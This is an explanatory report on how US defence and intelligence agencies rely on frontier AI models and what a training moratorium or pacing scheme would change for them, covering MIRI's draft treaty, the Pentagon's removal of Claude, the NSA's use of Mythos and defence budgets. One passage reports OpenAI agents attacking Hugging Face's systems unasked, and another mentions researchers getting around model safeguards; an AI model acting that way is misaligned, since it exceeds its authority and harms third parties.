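# Military and intelligence dependence on next-generation AI models under a training moratorium

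## What would a training moratorium stop?

A training moratorium, more often called a pause, bars developers from training artificial intelligence (AI) models above some limit but lets everyone keep using existing models. Most supporters fear that developers will lose control of systems much more capable than today's, and hope to use the time to make such systems safe.

Under a training moratorium, armed forces and intelligence agencies would keep the models they have but would not get the next generation, and they would need some reason to believe that foreign rivals were not getting it either. Whether they could accept this depends first on what the moratorium forbids, and "training" is a broader term than it sounds.

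### How developers make and use a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the prediction. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. "Compute" means either the amount of computation or the chips that supply it.

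The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as worked examples of good answers, or programming tasks where software can check the result and reward success. Customers can do post-training too. Fine-tuning a model on an agency's own data is one form of it. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is often another.

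Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, which doesn't change its parameters. Engineers can still improve the model's performance without training by building software around it, such as search tools, a memory, or a loop that lets it plan a task and check its own work. This software is called scaffolding.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. A moratorium would turn today's frontier models into frozen models, which would stay in use without more capable successors.

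| Activity | Does it change parameters? | Under a training-only moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model beyond the limit | Yes | Forbidden |
| Finishing a large run that began before the rule | Yes | Disputed |
| Large-scale post-training of an existing model | Yes | Disputed |
| Fine-tuning on an agency's own data | Yes | Disputed |
| Distilling a strong model into a smaller one | Yes | Disputed |
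| Releasing a model finished before the rule | No | Permitted |
| Inference | No | Permitted |
| Building new scaffolding | No | Permitted |

The disputes are mostly about post-training. It can add considerable capability with much less compute than pretraining, so developers could keep improving their existing models under a ban on pretraining alone. A ban on every change to parameters would prevent this, but it would also apply to a hospital adapting a small model to its own records. Drafters therefore tend to propose a compute limit, and what the moratorium would stop then depends largely on where they set it.

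A company may hold a finished model for months before releasing it, so an agency could still receive new models for a while after all large training had stopped.

### An agency with a million classified reports

Suppose an intelligence agency has a licensed copy of an existing model and wants it to work more like one of its own analysts, familiar with the agency's code names, formats and ways of grading a source. It holds a million classified reports of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) each, or a billion tokens in all. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one pass through the reports comes to

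6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The agency can go ahead if the moratorium covers only pretraining, but not if it covers all training. The most detailed proposal so far falls between these two cases. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which needs approval above 10²² FLOP and is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

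The agency's run is about one twenty-fourth of the lower limit, so it needs no permission. According to the paper, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach that limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week. The same chips would process the agency's reports in about seven hours.

Different rules would apply to a bigger model. If the agency trained a model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, and went through the reports twice, the run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Before starting, the agency would have to report the run to the treaty's technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve in writing. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and at the end.

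Scher and colleagues' notes list classified data among the material that staff might see. They provide for logged access and forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the building. But another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. An American or Chinese agency seems unlikely to submit its reporting archive on those terms.

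The agency would more likely stay under the limit by choosing a smaller model or fewer reports. It might also split the training into several runs, since the limits, read literally, apply to each run, though annexes still to be written could close that gap. Or it could leave the model's parameters unchanged and have the model search the reports when answering, which requires only inference and scaffolding and would give the agency part of what it wanted without any training. An agency with much more text would have a harder choice, because training the trillion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens would exceed 10²³ FLOP, where training is banned outright.

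### Four versions of a halt

Who a moratorium covers matters as much as what it prohibits. An agency would have quite different reasons to object to each of four possible arrangements.

In a *unilateral halt*, one country stops only its own developers. Even people who want a halt think poorly of this approach. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made a similar argument about companies. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had stopped short of calling for an immediate unilateral pause, arguing that one laboratory stopping alone would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed.

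A *unilateral halt with a defence exemption* stops commercial developers but lets the state train models for military and intelligence purposes. If the exemption covers only fine-tuning by military and intelligence agencies, it helps them little, because nobody would be pretraining newer models for them to fine-tune. If it lets a company pretrain frontier models for a defence customer, the training that the moratorium was meant to stop continues in secret.

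Several countries could instead agree to a *halt on trust*, in which they all accept and keep comparable limits at the same time (reciprocal restraint) but have no reliable way to check on each other. A government that cheats gains a head start, which is the capability lead it builds before the others detect the violation and resume training.

In a *verified halt*, each party would also check whether the others were keeping the agreement, with the help of inspectors, chip registers, sensors in data centres and ordinary espionage. This would expose defence ministries in the same way as the agency with the million reports, and the exposure would extend to their most secret buildings.

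### What the main proposals would freeze

The idea of a training moratorium first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The major laboratories did not heed the call. The letter did not mention military or intelligence use, and it gave no measure of "more powerful", so an agency that fine-tuned GPT-4 could not have known whether the pause applied to its work.

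MIRI's draft treaty is a verified halt, and a much stricter one. Besides the limits on existing models, it forbids anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had already passed that threshold when MIRI chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly released parameters, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. Those models would stay in use, but new ones would have to come from smaller training runs, so an agency's best general-purpose model might for years be one it already had when the treaty was signed.

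A compute limit alone would not stop AI capability from advancing. The authors cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a developer training at the limit could, after two years, match what takes nine times as much compute today. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and it requires owners to keep every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored facility. These measures go well beyond a training moratorium in the narrow sense, and the authors would keep them in place for decades if necessary. They call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

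They are also the only proposers here who deal directly with military computing. Their draft allows lighter checks at facilities that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In their notes, they concede that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres at all, but argue that someone must still verify that no dangerous training happens there. They also admit that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if other parties thought it unfair. The technical body may authorise exceptions for larger runs if it considers the activity safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Since the United States and China can each veto these decisions, an American military model could get an exception only if China did not veto it.

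The 2026 proposals from inside the industry are for slowdowns. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (the use of AI to develop better AI) through international coordination. Fortune reported the appeal (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later put the number of signatories at over 1,300.

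Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with a call for a slower pace. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), in the New York Times, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had quickly agreed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. It stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", although the headlines made the proposal sound close to a moratorium.

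The essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The last step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified. Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That had changed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without being asked to. In his view, an extra year or two for safety work before models reach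 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

A sequel at the end of November gave firmer numbers, which the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company was also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That delay is the closest the scheme comes to a training pause, and it applies to only one company, whose defence customers would get their next model a little later than planned.

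In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the national security grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay also supports talks with China on AI safety alongside continued export controls. Military planners who worry about rivals would share much of this reasoning.

In Congress, the nearest counterpart is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026, while they were still seeking comments on the bill's text. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, impose civil penalties for violations, and create a "targeted emergency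 authority to stop dangerous models". These measures would apply in only one country. The announcement mentions neither military use nor a general halt to training. The omission of military use could matter to an agency, because an emergency order might stop a model it already relies on.

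## How much do agencies depend on today's models?

How much an agency would lose under a moratorium depends on what it uses its models for. A model that summarises reports well enough today will still do so in five years, but one that searches computer networks for flaws loses value once an enemy has a better one. American agencies use models for both kinds of work, and a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became an unplanned test of how much the agencies depend on them. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from officials and contractors who had taken a side in that dispute.

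### Office work

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform for everyday AI use, lets staff chat with commercial models. It offered Google's Gemini first and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Some military leaders want AI for little more than paperwork. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) quoted the top enlisted official of US Special Operations Command, who saw AI taking over administrative tasks to give troops more time for their missions. Clerical work can also matter in combat. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told a congressional committee in May that troops had used AI "bots" during the war with Iran to turn top secret intelligence into a version classified only as secret. This took seconds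 and made the material easier to share with drone operators. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes at this, and a mistake could expose a source, but the task doesn't require a better model than an opponent's.

Complaints about GenAI.mil mostly concern the software around the models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports the experiences of officials who spoke anonymously. One had forbidden staff to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This official blamed missing connections, since GenAI.mil had no interface for other programs, did not let the official build agents, and could not work inside an email inbox.

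That is one person's estimate, and part of the gap may come from Claude being a different model. The restrictions may also have varied between users, since a GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors to build agents in July. But every obstacle the official listed involves scaffolding or permissions, which the Pentagon would still be allowed to fix under a training moratorium. A frozen model could therefore become much more useful for office work.

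### Targeting and intelligence analysis

The Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data from many systems for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth followed the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

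The armed forces would struggle without Maven. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

Agencies' dependence on the language model inside Maven, which was Claude until 2026, is harder to establish. Futurism's *Killer Claude*, relaying the Washington Post, dated Claude's integration to 2024, while GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026) said it arrived in Maven and on classified networks in July 2025. The Post's sources said that in the Iran war the system produced precise coordinates for missile strikes and ranked the targets by importance. Scientific American described a more modest role for Claude, which summarised information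 and could not fire weapons. Both accounts could be true if Claude summarised the intelligence and other parts of Maven handled the coordinates, but the public reporting doesn't separate their contributions.

GZERO Media also reported that the military could process five times as many targets a day with language models as without them. A moratorium would prevent only the further gain that the next generation of models might have brought, and nobody has published an estimate of that gain for Maven.

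Earlier experience suggests that much weaker AI can be very valuable in a well-organised targeting process. AP cited a case study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, published two years earlier by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Using AI well behind today's, the corps targeted artillery as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history, with 2,000 fewer people.

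In September, Mazol named a lack of secure compute as one of the biggest problems holding them back, and Stanley named poor data on supply chains, which the military would need in a war lasting months or years. Neither complained about the models' abilities. Mazol was asking Congress to pay for government-owned data centres, so he had a reason to stress compute. But additional secure compute and better data would both make existing models more useful.

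Today's AI was evidently good enough for a very large air campaign against Iran. It might not be enough against an enemy with comparable AI, because the side that finds and ranks targets faster could strike first. The Pentagon wants more speed. An official told AP that its efforts were focused on helping troops identify targets, and so strike them, more quickly.

Commanders also want to know what a system will do. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". A newer model may be more accurate, but it may also fail in ways its operators haven't yet learned to spot. A better model therefore has some value for targeting, but how much depends on the opponent and on how far commanders trust it.

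### Finding flaws in software

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American military networks, uses Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 to selected organisations only. A New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, reported that the NSA was using the model both to test the US military's defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

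In searching for network flaws, the user's advantage comes from having the strongest model. Suppose a military network has 40 flaws that an intruder could use. The defender's model finds 25 of them, and engineers repair those. A rival with the same model will mostly find flaws that have already been repaired. A rival with a newer model that finds the same 25 and ten more has ten ways in, even though the defender's model has not gotten worse. In practice, a rival with the same model might also get in, because two runs of one model can find different flaws and an intruder may need only one. But the defender's safety still depends on what the rival's model can find, whereas a memo or a budget table is equally useful whatever model the rival has.

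### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In summer 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified work. The Pentagon's leaders seem to have realized how much they relied on it only in January 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to cut off access.

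Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later said he had wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused an instruction during the next fight (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He also acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while other AI companies had been slower to send engineers to work with customers like it.

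Anthropic and the Pentagon then clashed over how the models could be used. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". In mid-February an official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

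On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and announced a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The designation is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Hegseth used it to bar military contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Formal notice followed on 5 March, according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

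The war with Iran had begun by then, and the military kept using Claude in it. On 17 March Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products. Such changes are slow, according to Scientific American, because engineers must remove each connection to the old model separately and the new model must pass security reviews before it is used on a classified system. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Operators must also unlearn habits they formed over months of learning how Claude in particular tends to go wrong.

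Officials' reports of progress don't quite agree. In August they told the New York Times that other models had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that once used it. According to Vincent, Michael put the figure at about 90% on 10 September and said that the work on Maven had finished "months ago" and the rest would be done by the end of the month. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying the BBC, reported that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of so many systems. The removal, carried out during a war, took a little over seven months instead of six.

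Contractors received more confusing instructions. In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest suppliers to remove all Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the reversal to Hegseth's difficulty in punishing a company on which the defence industry relied so heavily. Legal caution could explain it equally well, because the new message also warned that the guidance could change again with the litigation. Lockheed Martin, one of the recipients, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on any one language model.

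Courts have reached opposite results because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws. A federal court in California ruled against the ban in late August (Deutscher, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

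Most of what is known about how well the replacements work comes from people with reasons to praise them. Michael, who was defending his department's decision, said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, was defending his company's product when he said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither gave any measurements, such as error rates or the time analysts needed before and after the switch. But Maven kept running and gaining users throughout, which would have been unlikely if the new models had been much worse.

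### One supplier and all suppliers

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had models of similar strength. This is good evidence that no single developer is indispensable for intelligence analysis or targeting, but weak evidence about the effects of a moratorium, because a moratorium would stop the successors to all those models.

The switch may have depended on continued training. In February, the Pentagon said Anthropic's competitors were "just behind". By September, according to Michael, Maven's users preferred ChatGPT. OpenAI had improved its models in the meantime, and Michael specifically praised the newer versions. If a moratorium had begun in February, the Pentagon would have had to choose between keeping Claude on Anthropic's terms and accepting a somewhat weaker replacement indefinitely.

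The users' preference is also ambiguous. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude after deciding to remove it, so the users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. If so, their preference would show that people who work with Maven notice and value a newer model, but not that they need one, since the older model had supported the campaign in Iran.

Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should have several suppliers. He told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of who was right, because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier", and the leading company can change from month to month. Having several suppliers protects the military if one refuses a task, goes bankrupt or falls behind, but not if a rule stops every supplier at once.

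But a moratorium would remove part of the problem that worries Michael. If no American company could train a stronger model, the military would be much less likely to have picked the wrong one. It would still have to worry about a foreign rival that kept training models.

### The exception for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos barely two months after its break with Hegseth. A former official told the New York Times that "panic set in" when the administration realised what it had barred the Pentagon from using. Agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could have the model, and the White House opened talks with the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One administration official told Axios that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic" and that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to. Another accused the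 company of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government.

Axios reported in April that the NSA was already using an early version called Mythos Preview, even though the agency belongs to the Defense Department. Reuters relayed the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* but could not confirm it. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to help it use the model. Small Wars Journal's summary of that report, *Financial Times* (2026), noted that the extent of operational use, including any part in offensive missions, was unconfirmed.

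By August officials were telling the New York Times that the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, while the Pentagon still forbade Claude for intelligence analysis and for writing code. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and repairing vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. Tests of the model's ability to break into well-protected foreign networks were also under way. A senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

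The department accepted months of disruption to remove Claude from work that other models could do, but made an exception where it thought Anthropic was well ahead. This is the clearest public sign that the need for the strongest model is concentrated in cyber operations. The evidence is limited because the officials spoke anonymously and some were defending a tool they wanted to keep. The exception was also for experiments, so it shows how much the NSA expected from Mythos, which may differ from what it got.

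The official's remark about disarmament referred to giving up a model that the NSA already had, which a training moratorium would let the agency keep. Comparing a moratorium to disarmament would be fair if a rival trained something better while the United States paused. American experts still put China's lag at perhaps six months or less, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so the NSA might soon lose its advantage under a unilateral halt. If rivals also halted training, Mythos could remain among the best tools available to anyone.

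### Eighteen days in June

An agency can also lose a model that already exists, as the US government's actions in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees. The day before, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the Commerce Department's notice, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

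It is unclear whether American agencies also lost access. The order restricted only foreigners, and Axios had reported in April that the NSA was using the earlier Mythos Preview, which the agency may have been running separately from Anthropic's public service. The NSA could therefore have carried on as before, but no official has said so in the public accounts of the episode.

A training moratorium would not by itself cause such an interruption, but an agency that wanted to be sure of keeping access to its frozen models would still need either a firm promise of continued service or its own copies on computers that the developer could not switch off. This matters more to America's allies than to the Pentagon. A foreign defence ministry that relied on Fable 5 through Anthropic's service would have lost access on 12 June by order of another country's government, with little hope of a quick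 result in court.

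## How does defence procurement count on future models?

On 5 June 2026, a week before the order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump told national security agencies to make sure no company could switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system they depend on. That would protect the models agencies already have, but the same directive and a Pentagon strategy from January also treat an old model as a weakness in itself and instruct agencies to get new ones as fast as they can. The Pentagon has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars to build data centres, some for training its own models.

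A moratorium would cut off the new models that these plans assume. Much of the rest could go ahead.

### The 30-day rule

Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum he signed on 9 January. He described military AI as a race that the faster side would win. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

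The passage most relevant to a moratorium is headed "AI Model Parity". In it, Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange with developers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. A company that wants to sell the Pentagon a model must therefore be able to replace it quickly at every level of the armed forces.

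Because the time limit starts at public release, the rule doesn't cover a model that its developer keeps private or shares only with selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The rule also goes by date alone, so a new model that was slightly worse at military work than its predecessor would still count as the latest.

The Pentagon's other obligations make it hard to replace models quickly. Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, listed the rule among the strategy's binding directives, but noted that a new system's authority to operate, the security approval required to run on a government network, routinely takes three to six months or longer. Congress has added to the work. According to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a policy against threats such as model tampering and a team to set standards for testing models. Each new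 model requires another round of this work, so a moratorium would give the testers time to catch up.

Hegseth's rule on modular architecture is meant to make replacement easier. Programme managers must insist on documented interfaces, so that another company can connect a component without help from the main contractor. Removing Claude took seven months, which suggests how much time this could save. Under a moratorium, the Pentagon would no longer need the interfaces for new generations of models, but it could still use them to change suppliers or to add a better search tool to a model it already had.

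### Seven projects and a judgment about risk

The strategy also started seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users due within six months, by 9 July.

Three of the seven projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of using AI in combat, Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) for managing battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is supposed to make deterrence more dynamic, an aim the strategy barely explains. The remaining two are GenAI.mil, the chat platform, and Enterprise Agents, which automates office procedures.

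The project leaders had six months to produce a first demonstration, so they had to rely mostly on existing models. The projects still grew quickly. By mid-May, GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents, according to Stanley's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).

Hegseth's view of risk is a bigger obstacle to a pause than any of the projects. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and most supporters of a moratorium want one because they think alignment is far from solved. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices. The strategy doesn't define it, and the sentence comes right after an instruction to measure adoption rates, so Hegseth may have meant some of both,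 but he considered delay the greater risk in either case.

He gave no estimate of either risk. His reasoning assumes a race, since waiting does little harm if nobody else is moving. A verified halt would remove part of that race. Rivals could still adopt existing models faster than the United States, but they couldn't train better ones. The sentence is also about how quickly the forces adopt AI, and a commander could follow it fully with existing models. Still, officials who will accept imperfect alignment to deploy a few months sooner seem unlikely to give up a whole generation of models to give researchers time to work on alignment.

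### Memorandum 11

Trump's directive of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), similarly told the intelligence agencies and everyone else who runs national security systems to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". That deadline is vaguer than the Pentagon's 30 days, but the directive isn't limited to publicly released models, so an agency could cite it when asking for early access to a model like Mythos.

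Defence and intelligence leaders had until 3 October to revise their procurement so that they could take on new models quickly from several vendors, "closing the capability gap" between the public and national security staff. Officials had until 3 September to produce a plan for computing that included high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes these as facilities "to run future AI systems". A training moratorium would permit running such systems, and if the next generation never arrived, the facilities could serve more users of the current one.

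These demands will probably end up in contracts, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The ban on remote shutdown would matter more under a moratorium, because an agency that lost its model would have no newer one to switch to.

Trump's memorandum is more careful about safety than Hegseth's strategy. It requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to give priority to research on those qualities. A pause is meant to allow time for the same research. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements. But the memorandum does not set a level of controllability that a new model must reach before agencies may use it.

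Nguyen also described the government as a customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Its upgrades come from training that companies do mainly for other customers. A halt to commercial training would therefore end those upgrades even if the law exempted the Pentagon, unless the Pentagon paid for frontier training itself. Nguyen's co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change from President Biden's policy (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*), so a later administration might keep much of this one's approach.

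### Where the money would go

The contracts with AI laboratories are small by Pentagon standards. In July 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The four companies could therefore receive at most $800 million in total, and may have received much less. The awards were for "agentic AI workflows", in which agents take over parts of military jobs. This work is mostly scaffolding and integration, and could continue with frozen models.

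The fiscal 2027 budget request is more than a hundred times larger. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War asks for $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy.

| Request | $ billion | What it buys | Under a training moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Drones, defences against them, logistics, operators | Keeps nearly all its purpose |
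| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Secure data centres and chips | Loses the part meant for large-scale training |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified | Unknown |
| Pace-setting projects | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance | Keeps most of its purpose |

More than half of the money is for drones. Within that, $16.9 billion would buy unmanned vehicles, $14.4 billion would defend over 250 sites against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion would go to logistics. Only the $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together depends much on progress in AI. A moratorium with a compute limit would hardly affect that software, because a drone can carry only a small model. A ban on all training would be more serious, because engineers couldn't train a drone's model to recognise a new enemy vehicle.

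The Pentagon also seems most determined to protect this part of the request. The group in charge of it received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and would get $54.6 billion in 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Emil Michael said in June that if Congress refused the extra money, the department would consider how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026).

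A moratorium would do the most damage to the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, which Stanley described to Congress in three tiers. Tier 1 would be national centres of 100 megawatts or more, where the Pentagon could "train the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Tier 2 centres, of 10 megawatts or more, would serve regional commands and be particularly useful for fine-tuning models, for example on local dialects in intercepted messages. Tier 3 would put data centres of up to one megawatt on trucks, trains and ships, where they could analyse drone footage without an outside connection.

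Tier 3 is for inference, so it would keep its purpose. Tier 2 would keep its purpose as long as the rules allowed moderate fine-tuning. Tier 1 would lose its main purpose, because a centre of that size could reach the strictest proposed limit, the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a new model, in roughly four hours. This estimate assumes that each H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so that 100 megawatts would power about 70,000 of them. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform a hundredth of the FLOP allowed.

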